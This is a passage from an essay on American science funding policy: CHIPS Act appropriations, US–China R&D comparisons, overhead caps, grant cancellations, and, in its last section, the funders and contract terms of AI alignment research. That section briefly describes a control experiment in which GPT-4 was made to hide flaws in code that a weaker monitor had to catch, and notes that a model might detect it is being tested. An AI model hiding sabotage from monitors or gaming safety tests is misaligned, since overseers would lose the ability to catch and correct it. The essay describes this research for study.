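Advocates of science funding could then point to a single rival again, this time China. Between 2019 and 2021 at least ten reports on American science policy appeared, and Issues in Science and Technology's *The Next 75 Years of US Science and Innovation Policy* found remarkable agreement among them. Most recommended more money and more attention to practical results. One recommended doubling federal R&D spending as a share of the economy, which would cost about $150 billion a year.

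In May 2020 Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act. It would have renamed the NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and authorized $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate focused on ten fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology.

After two years of bargaining, the bill became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The NSF kept its name and got a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships. The Act authorized $81 billion for the agency over five years, only $20 billion of it for the new directorate. This split favored the scientists who had feared that technology would take over the NSF, but the authorization did not guarantee funding.

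The next table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures, with the 2026 appropriation from COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of the authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion, including a $1 billion supplement | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion, of which the president canceled $0.2 billion | 54% |
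| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Undecided in early December 2026 | – |

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $26.7 billion more for the NSF over the first four years than the $35.4 billion the agency would have received at its 2022 funding level. Congress provided about $1.4 billion of that increase, or 5 percent. The semiconductor industry did much better because the Act appropriated its $52.7 billion directly.

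The gap will probably widen in 2027. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut for the NSF, while their Senate counterparts proposed a modest increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion and says the money will keep the country at the forefront of fields such as quantum science and artificial intelligence. The 2022 Act authorized $14.7 billion for the agency's research account, but the White House had asked for $3.4 billion (*National Science Foundation*, 2026).

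Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the NSF, calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the agency's 2026 budget was almost exactly the same as its 2006 budget after inflation. Fear of an economic rival has helped persuade Congress to pass authorization laws, but it has done much less to get Congress to appropriate the money. The NIH's budget doubled without the threat of a foreign rival. Sputnik did bring the NSF money quickly, but people found a Soviet satellite overhead more alarming than a declining share of world research.

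### How the two countries compare

The official comparison now puts China slightly ahead in total spending. Most of the American figures below come from the National Science Board's 2026 report, as summarized in Agarwal's article for the Association of American Universities, *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending in 2024, adjusted for prices | $1,009 billion | $1,028 billion |
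| The same at market exchange rates | $1,009 billion | about $540 billion |
| R&D as a share of the economy, 2024 | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Basic research as a share of R&D | about 15%, early 2020s | 7.2%, 2025 |
| New science and engineering doctorates | 45,000 in 2023 | 53,000 in 2022 |
| Share of the world's science and engineering papers, 2024 | 12% | 31% |

The first two rows differ because of purchasing-power parity. Hourihan explains in *It's Official* that this method converts currencies so that a dollar buys roughly the same goods and services in each country. China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), which implies about 3.63 trillion in 2024. At Xinhua's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the 2024 total is about $540 billion. The official comparison implies a rate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, because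 rent and meals are cheaper in China and wages are lower. A Shanghai chemist's salary of 350,000 yuan therefore counts as $52,000 of research spending at the exchange rate and $99,000 at purchasing-power parity.

The second figure better reflects the value of the chemist's work, which may be as good as that of an American paid twice as much. But it overstates spending on imported equipment such as an electron microscope, which costs a Chinese laboratory as many dollars as an American one. If a fifth of Chinese spending goes on goods with a world price, converting only the rest at purchasing-power parity gives a total of about $930 billion, 8 percent less than the American total.

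The gap between the official totals is under 2 percent, and NCSES warns that the American figures for 2024 are estimates it will probably revise. China's statistics office still calls the country the world's second-largest investor in R&D. The think tank ITIF (2026) adjusts for researchers' wages in seven advanced industries and finds Chinese companies 6 percent ahead, but only after leaving out software and biopharmaceuticals, where American companies spend heavily.

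The two countries spend similar amounts on R&D overall, and China's spending is growing faster. The gap is much wider in basic research, which was the subject of Bush's argument. Even at purchasing-power parity, China spends roughly $80 billion a year on basic research, against about $150 billion for the United States. Like Japan before it, China became a technological rival while spending a far smaller share of its R&D on basic research than the United States did. But China's spending on basic research grew 13.3 percent in 2025, faster than the rest of its R&D.

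China has four times as many people, so the United States still trains many more doctoral scientists per head. It relies on international students, who earn 38 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering. About two-thirds of these graduates are still in the country ten years later.

Reports disagree about who leads in highly cited papers because China publishes more of them, but they make up a larger share of American papers. The National Science Board uses the share of each country's papers that rank among the world's most cited 1 percent. China's share rose from 0.4 percent in 2006 to 1.3 percent in 2022, but the United States is still ahead (NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*). Because China publishes more than two and a half times as many papers, the United States would need about 3.4 percent of its papers in the top group to match China's total,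 which is far above the real figure.

Citation counts may make Chinese science look stronger than it is, because scientists everywhere tend to cite their compatriots. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in 2024 that this tendency is strongest in China, and that correcting for it puts China fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

### The economic argument and its weak point

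Economists have a good argument for government funding of basic research. A company that discovers something fundamental can seldom stop competitors from using it, so it gets only part of the benefit and does less research than the country needs. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated in 2023 that the federal government's nondefense R&D since World War II has returned 140 to 210 percent to the American economy. Even if the true return is half that, the government has spent too little.

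The same reasoning weakens the case for funding science to compete with other countries, because countries can't keep basic knowledge from each other any more than companies can. A chemist in Beijing can read a Stanford paper on the day it appears. A country that cared only about its own growth might let others pay for the research and concentrate on using the results, much as Bush said Americans had once done with European science. The technique behind the best-known Covid-19 vaccine came partly from research at the University of Pennsylvania, but a German company, BioNTech, turned it into a product. Americans still got the vaccine, and Pfizer, an American company, made a lot of money selling it.

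In a 2007 essay, "The Post-Scientific Society", Christopher Hill, a science policy scholar at George Mason University, argued that the Gathering Storm report was preparing the United States for the wrong future. He expected much basic research to move abroad, as manufacturing had, and American companies to make their money by combining the world's science with design, organization and an understanding of what customers want. The country would still need scientists, partly to understand what others had discovered.

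How far Hill was right depends on how quickly knowledge travels, which economists have tried to measure.

- In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson compared patents that cited an earlier invention with similar patents that did not. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same country, state and city, which suggests that ideas spread first to neighbors.
- In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean matched the patents more closely by technology. The advantage of being in the same state or city disappeared, but the advantage of being in the same country remained.
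- In 1999 Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents and productivity in five rich countries to estimate that foreign research was about two-thirds as potent as research at home.

By the last estimate, a country gains as much from $150 million of research abroad, which other countries pay for, as from $100 million of its own. The data predate the spread of the web and China's rise, so the advantage of doing research at home may have changed. That advantage also seems to depend on skilled people staying near each other, as they did in the clusters that grew from the wartime contracts.

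This evidence supports funding research at home more than it supports competing with other countries. Research at home brings extra benefits and trains people who can use discoveries from anywhere. But a country also benefits from research done elsewhere, so it does not necessarily lose when its share of the world total falls. ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) notes that the American share fell from 69 percent in 1960 to under 30 percent in 2023. Americans became much richer over those years, and American R&D still grew 3.4 percent after inflation in 2024, according to the OECD (2026).

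Rivalry is a stronger reason to fund research on weapons, since one side's better missile makes the other less safe. It may also be a stronger reason in an industry with room for only a few producers, such as advanced chips. Both exceptions are reasons to support particular technologies, but they give little reason to fund astronomy or the social sciences.

### Must the United States lead everywhere?

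On December 5, 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advocacy group focused on technological competition with China, called for a new version of Bush's report. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026) says Bush's division of labor between government, universities and industry is "gone" because companies now own the most advanced research tools, artificial intelligence is changing how people make discoveries, and the United States has a "peer competitor".

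The point about companies is strong, because business now pays for 75 percent of American R&D and the federal government for 19 percent. The point about a competitor is weaker, because the United States had a military equal for most of the Cold War, when the old arrangement was at its most generous.

Melissa Flagg, a former Pentagon research official, argued a month earlier in *Getting the Questions Right Is Very, Very Important* (2026) that leading in every field was a strategy for one period, not a permanent necessity. It suited the 1960s, when Washington paid for much of the world's research and American factories could use the results. As an example, Flagg cites attacks in 2026 in which hackers linked to Iran broke into the controls of at least 55 town water systems through well-known flaws in equipment that small utilities had bought because it was cheap. Better research would not have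 protected taxpayers from these attacks, even though they had funded research for eighty years in return for security.

The attacks show that a leader in research can neglect basic protection, but not that research caused the neglect, because securing 55 small utilities would cost very little next to a trillion dollars of R&D. Flagg's more general point still holds. A country that can't lead everywhere has to decide where leading matters, and promising to stay ahead of China in everything avoids that decision.

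Roger Pielke, who had proposed rethinking the contract in 1998, had grown tired of hearing about Bush. His essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2020) begins with a graduate student who threatened to throw up if assigned another article on Bush. Pielke argued that the frontier metaphor works as a "sedative" that lets scientists take credit for everything good that follows research without feeling responsible for the rest, such as a scientific superpower's poor handling of the pandemic. He also noted that the Endless Frontier Act used Bush's language for a program much closer to the agricultural research of the 1920s, in which the government chose the goals.

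It is hard to show that a metaphor caused any of this, and Pielke blames incompetent leaders first for the pandemic response. But he is right about the Act. Scholars in China have described the same change, from a contract centered on science to one organized around missions and national competition. They think the change is still unsettled and reflects American circumstances, so other countries need not follow it.

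### What rivalry does to scientists' autonomy

When the government funded science to counter the Soviet threat, it often let scientists choose their own problems because it wanted strength in physics generally. Funding justified by economic competition instead targets a list of specific technologies. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the NSF's director to keep such a list up to date and reserves some scholarships for the fields on it.

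The list began to matter more when the promised money did not arrive. In *IMHO* (2026), Widder compares 2024 and 2026, two years in which the NSF's research account was the same size to the dollar. The technology directorate's budget rose 46 percent, to $901 million, while the six older directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent and biology lost 27 percent. Congress had said that no directorate's budget should fall by more than 5 percent.

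Measuring from 2024 makes the directorate's growth look dramatic, because its budget had just been cut from about $880 million. Its gain also equals only a third of what the other directorates lost. The trend is still clear since 2021, with the programs now in the technology directorate growing 144 percent and the older directorates shrinking 17 percent, before adjusting for inflation. The technology directorate's planned X-Labs would also operate outside the rules for ordinary grants, paying teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones. But the directorate still receives only 13 percent of the research account, far below the 60 percent that Mikulski wanted for strategic research in 1993.

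Rivalry also affects whom scientists may work with. In 1985, after a scare about Soviet agents collecting American research, President Reagan adopted a simple rule. The government should classify research that would be dangerous to release and leave other fundamental research open. The newer rules apply to people and their connections, even when the research is unclassified:

- Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign jobs and funding.
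- The CHIPS and Science Act bars anyone in a "malign" foreign recruitment program from working on federal research awards.
- Universities must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries to the NSF.
- Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval.

Some of the danger is real. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment program and hiding the income. But several other cases against academics collapsed, and in 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, under which it had brought them. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about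 leaving will stay.

Security screening is a form of audit, and it drives away honest researchers as well as creating paperwork. Losing them is unusually harmful to a country that gets more than a third of its new doctoral scientists from abroad. Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University argues in Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* that China's spending is less of a danger to the American economy than American disinvestment and tighter limits on collaboration. There is good economic evidence for her point about collaboration. If foreign research is two-thirds as useful as domestic research, a country that stops its scientists from working with the largest foreign producer of papers gives up a good deal of useful research it could have had for free.

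## Overhead, grant conditions and political control of federal research money

The federal government can impose security rules on universities it doesn't run, because they depend on its research grants. This dependence grew over decades and later gave the government power over matters that had little to do with research.

### How universities came to depend on grants

In the 1950s NIH officials crossed the country asking universities to apply for money, but by 1960 universities were seeking it themselves. In a report that year, the president's science advisers recommended that federal grants cover more salaries and overhead. As Stephan recounts, they also warned against making a professor "partly or wholly responsible for raising his own salary". Universities ignored the warning, and by 1968–69 almost half of the country's medical school faculty drew some pay from the federal government.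 By the 2010s, medical school faculty who didn't treat patients routinely covered nearly all of their salaries with grants.

Graduate students also came to depend on research grants. Bush had wanted the government to support them with fellowships, but professors increasingly hired them as assistants on grants, so a student's income could end when the professor's project did.

While the NIH budget was doubling, universities expected the growth to continue and borrowed to build laboratories. Their biomedical research space grew by a third between 2001 and 2006. The average medical school's yearly debt payments on buildings rose from $3.5 million in 2003 to $6.9 million in 2008. By then, the NIH budget was shrinking after inflation. Stephan compares the modern university to a shopping mall that rents space to professors, who pay with their grants.

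In *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* (2020), the political scientist Frank Laird traces the shortage of grant money to the funding of individual projects, which let any university compete and led hundreds to build research programs. The number of universities awarding PhDs rose from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003. New PhDs in science and engineering rose from 936 a year to more than 41,000 in 2016. Many of them wanted grants and students of their own, so demand grew faster than any budget could. The NIH funded about a third of proposals in the late 1990s but less than a fifth in the 2010s, even though its budget had doubled.

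Laird calls this path dependency, meaning that each investment in the system makes it more expensive to change. Because of the same growth, science had supporters in every state, which helped it in Congress. But a university with salaries and debts to pay can hardly refuse new conditions on its grants.

### What overhead pays for

Indirect costs, or overhead, are expenses that many projects share, such as buildings, electricity, safety staff and accountants. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, which pays that percentage of most of a grant's direct costs as overhead. The NIH paid 8 percent at first and 25 percent by 1958. Before the recent dispute, rates averaged 28 percent and some exceeded 60 percent, according to The College Fix.

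Suppose a laboratory needs $500,000 a year in direct costs. The overhead rate doesn't apply to the $100,000 that pays for large equipment and students' tuition.

| | Negotiated rate of 60% | Cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Costs the rate applies to | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Overhead | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Total grant | $740,000 | $560,000 |

Even at the 60 percent rate, overhead is 32 percent of the total. A cap is attractive because $7.4 million would pay for 13 of these grants instead of 10. But the university would have to find another $180,000 a year for each one, because the building would cost as much to run as before.

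Supporters of a cap on overhead point out that universities accept overhead rates of 15 percent or less from many private foundations. Universities reply that foundations often let them charge some shared costs directly to a project, and that universities can afford low rates on a small part of their income. The second reply is a weaker defense than it sounds, because it suggests that other funders, including taxpayers, are subsidizing the foundations' research.

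### The Stanford affair

In 1990 Paul Biddle, a Navy official who oversaw research contracts at Stanford, complained that the university was charging the government far too much for overhead. Its rate was then 74 percent. Representative Dingell held a hearing in March 1991, where members learned that the charges included part of the cost of flowers and antique furniture for the president's house, and depreciation on a yacht. The government cut Stanford's rate to 55.5 percent, and the university's president, Donald Kennedy, announced his resignation that summer.

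Few members of Congress could have said whether 74 percent was a fair overhead rate, but everyone could see why charging for a yacht was a problem. Biddle had estimated the overcharging at hundreds of millions of dollars, but in 1994 the government settled for $1.2 million and said it had found no fraud.

The affair had already led the White House budget office, in 1991, to cap the administrative part of overhead at 26 percent for all universities, while leaving the part for buildings open to negotiation. Stephan thinks limits like these help explain why the share of research costs that universities pay themselves rose from 8 percent in 1963 to 20 percent in 2009.

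### The 15 percent cap and the courts

The second Trump administration moved much faster. On Friday, February 7, 2025, the NIH announced that it would pay 15 percent overhead on every grant, including existing ones, starting the next business day. It estimated that this would free about $4 billion a year for direct costs. States, universities and medical associations sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the cap.

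In 2017, the first Trump administration proposed capping NIH overhead payments at 10 percent, and Congress responded with a clause in the health spending law that stopped the NIH from replacing negotiated rates. In its 2019 budget proposal, the administration acknowledged that the clause prevented it from imposing the cap and asked Congress to remove it. Law & Crime quotes the court as observing that Congress instead reenacted the clause every year.

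On January 5, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the cap violated both this clause and the health department's own regulations (Venable, *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful*, 2026). The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court. It also dropped its appeals over similar caps at the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the NSF (FABBS, *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, 2026). In August, a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap (Thomas and Scarcella, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research*, 2026).

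The president's budget request for 2027 includes the 15 percent cap again. This time the administration is asking Congress, which has the power to approve it.

Research organizations had meanwhile designed a replacement for negotiated rates. Ten associations formed a group under Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's first-term science adviser. AIP describes the group's two draft models as opposite extremes. One was simple but could not reflect the variety of research. The other listed shared costs item by item for each grant and added a fixed percentage for general operations. After tests by universities and public meetings that drew more than 400 questions and comments, the group settled on the model described in the Joint Associations Group's *The Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) Model* (2025).

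FAIR moves more of the shared costs into each project's budget, so the budget for a mathematics project wouldn't include the cost of an animal facility used by other studies. This should make overhead easier to defend, because universities would find it harder to charge an unrelated expense, such as a yacht, to cancer research. But FAIR requires more detailed accounting and wouldn't necessarily cost taxpayers less. According to AAMC, the final 2026 spending laws included language supporting work on overhead. In February 2026, the group was still trying to get FAIR adopted.

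### Terminations and settlements

From early 2025, agencies also canceled active grants, often because they concerned diversity, gender or misinformation. The agencies relied mainly on a federal regulation that lets them end awards that no longer serve their priorities. Rogers (2026), in *America’s compact between science and politics is broken*, reports that the government froze or canceled thousands of grants, and that the status of perhaps 2,600, worth about $1.4 billion, was still unresolved in June 2026.

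The courts have given researchers only partial protection. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people seeking money from canceled NIH grants probably had to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles financial claims against the government. Ordinary federal courts could still review the policies behind the cancellations. A laboratory might therefore prove that a policy was illegal and still wait years for its money.

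At several universities the government froze most research funding at once. It usually cited Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial and ethnic discrimination in federally funded programs, and accused the universities of failing to protect Jewish students. Title VI allows the government to cut off money only for the program at fault, and only after a hearing and a report to Congress, but the administration generally froze the money before taking those steps.

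Four universities agreed to pay to get their funding back.

| University | Date of settlement | Funding at stake | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | July 2025 | About $400 million in canceled grants | $221 million |
| Brown | July 2025 | About $510 million | $50 million over ten years, for job training |
| Cornell | November 2025 | Over $250 million | $60 million, half of it for farm research |
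| Northwestern | November 2025 | About $790 million | $75 million |

Universities might have agreed to these payments even if they expected to win in court. Harvard refused the government's demands about hiring, admissions and governance, lost access to more than $2 billion, and won its case in September 2025. More than a year later it was still defending the ruling on appeal, although the judges seemed skeptical of the government's position, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. Harvard has the largest endowment of any American university, and few others could wait so long.

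### The compact for universities

In October 2025 the administration offered nine universities the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education. Universities that signed would freeze tuition for five years, limit international students to 15 percent of undergraduates, stop considering race or sex in admissions, and change or close departments that belittled conservative ideas. In return they would get preference for federal money.

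No law created the compact, and the administration presented it as voluntary. MIT was the first to refuse, saying that scientific merit alone should decide research funding. Most of the other universities also refused, and none of the nine had signed by the November 2025 deadline.

The compact was a written contract, unlike the one for science that people had argued about for decades, but almost none of its terms concerned research. A university with excellent physicists could lose its preference for federal funding because of its tuition fees. The compact makes sense only if federal research money is a reward for good institutions rather than a payment for work the country wants done.

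### Political review of awards

An executive order of August 7, 2025, told agencies to have political appointees review new grants. On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office and 41 grant-making offices and agencies proposed turning the order into a binding regulation. According to Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026), a senior appointee would have to review every discretionary grant, awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and agencies could end them at any time. Peer review would be only advisory.

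The rule would also restrict work with other countries. In an interview for *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026), a physicist who had helped find the Higgs boson at CERN said the rule would have stifled that work.

The budget office received almost half a million comments and missed its target of finishing the rule by October 1. In September Congress barred it from issuing the rule until December 11, 2026. The NSF has backed away from copying the proposal, but other agencies are still writing pieces of it into their policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the biologists' association AIBS. The 2025 order remains in force.

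### The firing of the National Science Board

In late April 2026 President Trump fired the National Science Board. The White House cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about officials who make important decisions without Senate confirmation or a confirmed superior. The argument has some force, because the NSF's founding law lets the board set policy, and in 2011 Congress dropped that law's requirement that the Senate confirm board members, to reduce its own workload.

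In *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?*, a July 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, M. Anthony Mills doubts that the White House carried out the firing in good faith but thinks Congress did create a real legal problem. The board had become mostly advisory in practice, so its removal changed fewer daily decisions than one would expect from its legal powers. But the NSF had also gone more than a year without a confirmed director, which left it with very little Senate-confirmed leadership.

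### What Congress did with the budget

For 2026, the president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion, and the NIH's by about 40 percent. Congress instead cut the NSF's budget by about 3 percent and slightly increased the NIH's. House and Senate committees have also rejected the president's deepest proposed cuts to the NSF for 2027, but neither bill had become law by early December. Agencies were then operating on stopgap funding due to expire on December 11.

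Rogers reports that the NSF and the NIH were making only three-quarters of their usual number of awards, even though the budget had been saved. One reason is that the White House had told the NIH to pay for more multiyear grants in full at the start, so the same money funded fewer projects.

The executive branch can also act on a proposed cut before Congress votes. Rogers describes AXIS, an X-ray telescope that NASA had given $5 million to develop. Its lead astronomer said the team was "never canceled" but "just starved to death." The project lost 20 people to a campaign to shrink the federal workforce. NASA's Goddard center then moved engineers to work that the president's budget would keep, which delayed the first cost estimate until September 2025. The estimate was 10 percent too high, and a government shutdown left the team two weeks to fix it. NASA rejected the result.

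### Accountability or breach?

Defenders of the new controls say elected officials should decide how to spend public money. The American Mind's *Science for the People*, an essay from a conservative institute, argues that anonymous reviewers answer to nobody, while voters can blame a named agency head. Scientists may know their own fields, but they have no special knowledge of what the public should want from research. This argument is close to Truman's view in 1947 and is a good one for letting officials set priorities.

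It is a weaker argument for canceling grants at will. The same essay proposes giving scientists full-time salaries for half-time jobs so they can follow their curiosity, which would require far more security than a grant that an official can end at any moment. It also praises SpaceX as a model of accountability, but NASA can see whether a rocket reached orbit, while an appointee who cancels a five-year study in its second year will never know what it would have found.

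Critics see a breach of the postwar bargain, and their best evidence is unstable funding. If a five-year project has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its money for reasons unrelated to its quality, its chance of finishing is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The government would then pay for many unfinished experiments, and sensible researchers would choose shorter ones. Bush put stable funding first among his five principles for this reason.

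People who make the accountability argument also have to specify which elected officials they mean. Congress voted against the overhead cap and the deepest budget cuts, and it suspended the grant rule. On those questions, the administration's opponents were defending decisions by elected representatives as well as scientists' autonomy.

Mills fears that research priorities will swing every four to eight years if presidents control research directly. Congress has been steadier, so Mills wants it to take the lead rather than simply restore the old board. Congress would bring back Senate confirmation of board members, then reconsider whether the board should govern or advise and whether it should include people from outside science, as Kilgore wanted. Confirmation alone would give only modest protection, because it affects who joins the board but not whether a president can fire them, and a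 friendly Senate may approve whomever the president chooses.

Research might be better protected if officials set the priorities for new grants, and answered for them, but let existing grants run to the end of their term unless the researcher broke the rules or Congress withdrew the money. Universities would still be vulnerable when a grant expired, so they would also need to pay more salaries from their own income, though most have spent sixty years coming to rely more on grants for salaries.

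## Who funds AI alignment research and what funders ask in return

The US government can put so many conditions on university research because universities have few other large funders. AI alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend and to find out whether they do, has different funders. As far as anyone can tell, AI companies and a few philanthropists pay for most of it, and governments pay for much less.

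### What alignment researchers do

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks how people can stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems try to, and how people can design systems that don't try to take them.

AI control is work on stopping AI models from taking dangerous actions. In a 2023 experiment, the nonprofit Redwood Research had the AI model GPT-4 write programs and sometimes hide a flaw in them. A weaker but more trusted model picked out the most suspicious programs for people to check. A safeguard like this succeeds if few flaws get through and people don't have to check every program.

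Other projects aim to produce models that behave well in the first place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its answers, but many settings of those numbers can give good answers, and it is hard to predict which one training will reach. The Stanford method is meant to reach each kind of setting with a known probability. The researchers can test this by training models and comparing the results with the predicted probabilities. They must also show that they can steer training toward well-behaved models, which is probably harder.

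LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. This would work only if the words reflected what the system was computing and people could catch errors by reading them.

Funders of alignment research have an unusually bad delegation problem, because even the researchers may not know whether they have succeeded. A model that passes every safety test may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested, or the testers may have missed the dangerous case. Success is easiest to judge when a project makes a prediction, as the Stanford one does.

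### Where the money comes from

The table lists the main funders with publicly available figures, along with the companies. The figure for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) comes from a MATS fellowship notice, *Coefficient Giving*. The others come from the funders' own announcements.

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | No reliable public total | Their own alignment teams and some outside grants |
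| Coefficient Giving | Over $150 million in 2025 | Technical AI safety |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), UK | £59 million over several years, from 2024 | Safeguarded AI, a program seeking mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | £27 million (about $36 million), first round | 60 projects |
| National Science Foundation | $20 million, announced in 2023, partly from Open Philanthropy | Safety of systems that learn from data |
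| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, announced in 2025 | 27 projects on the science of AI safety |

Companies probably spend the most on alignment research, which their own researchers carry out, but their spending is the hardest to measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could call the same work alignment or product development. Company commitments can also be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later.

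Coefficient Giving is the largest known funder outside the AI companies. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* puts Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant at $160 million. The grant went to a group formed when the research organizations Timaeus and Resolution merged. Timaeus had started with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023. This suggests that small, early grants can matter a great deal, but Manifund chose a successful example while raising money.

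Adding up public announcements could count some of the money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the nonprofit's backers, so part of that sum may already be in those funders' own totals. Other grants never become public, and *AI safety funder bulletin* has no total for Coefficient Giving's nonpublic grants. The National Science Foundation's current spending is hard to establish because alignment projects can fall under much broader computer science programs.

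The British government spends far more on protecting people from AI misuse than on alignment. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a plan from October worth about £600 million, more than 20 times as much as the Alignment Project. The largest part is for defense against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists £70 million for a center that looks for weaknesses in computer systems.

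The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly evaluates models. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such agreements give officials access to the models, but they do not replace grants to people developing better tests.

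### What the Alignment Project asks for

The Alignment Project has published its terms in unusual detail. The funder names the problems and researchers propose how to solve them, which is closer to how the wartime research office worked than to what Bush wanted in peacetime. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria for proposals: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team had a few weeks to improve its proposal with help from one of the institute's researchers. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that nobody would judge one they had helped to write.

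The projects are short. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the program in general. Applicants asked how they could hire anyone when work was supposed to start about two weeks after they signed the agreement. The institute told them to build recruitment into their timetables.

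A model contract from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT, shows how closely the government watches the projects it pays for itself:

- The researchers report every month, and the department pays only after they have done the work and covered its costs.
- The department can stop paying, or demand money back, if it thinks progress is unsatisfactory.
- Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, whatever the quality of the work.
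- The researchers' institution owns any inventions, but the department gets a free, worldwide license to use the results in support of other projects.

The license is broader than the one the US government keeps under the Bayh-Dole Act, because the department can also let other people use the work and sell products based on it. This could help alignment, since a method that makes models safer does little good if only one company can use it.

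Monthly reviews should catch a stalled project early, but the contract gives researchers almost none of the stability that Bush put first. Wartime contracts were about as short, but researchers could expect a renewal for good work, which alignment researchers have less reason to expect. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round was coming. By August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund was closed and unlikely to run a similar program that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

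Grantees can also get advice from the institute's alignment researchers and computing credits. Amazon's cloud business provided £5 million in credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). At the end of a project, the institute reviews a final report to check whether the team delivered what it promised. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. Companies that apply may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and their investors may want to keep some results private.

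### The terms of other funders

Private funders seem to ask for less paperwork. According to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), the organization can make a gift with a simple letter or a grant with a fuller contract. It pays for long projects one year at a time and expects to continue paying for them if the science goes well. For grants it began offering in December 2023, OpenAI asked researchers only to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end.

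Funders can shape which questions researchers study even when they require little reporting. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals listed 21 research areas and offered about $40 million, with more available for good applications, according to Longterm Wiki. Its staff also look for gaps in the field and help start organizations to fill them. Coefficient Giving's separate *Request for Proposals* for work on AI policy typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

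ARIA's program directors each design a program and choose teams for it, much as managers do at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its Safeguarded AI program has funded specialists in formal verification, who try to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to judge whether the specification rules out everything dangerous.

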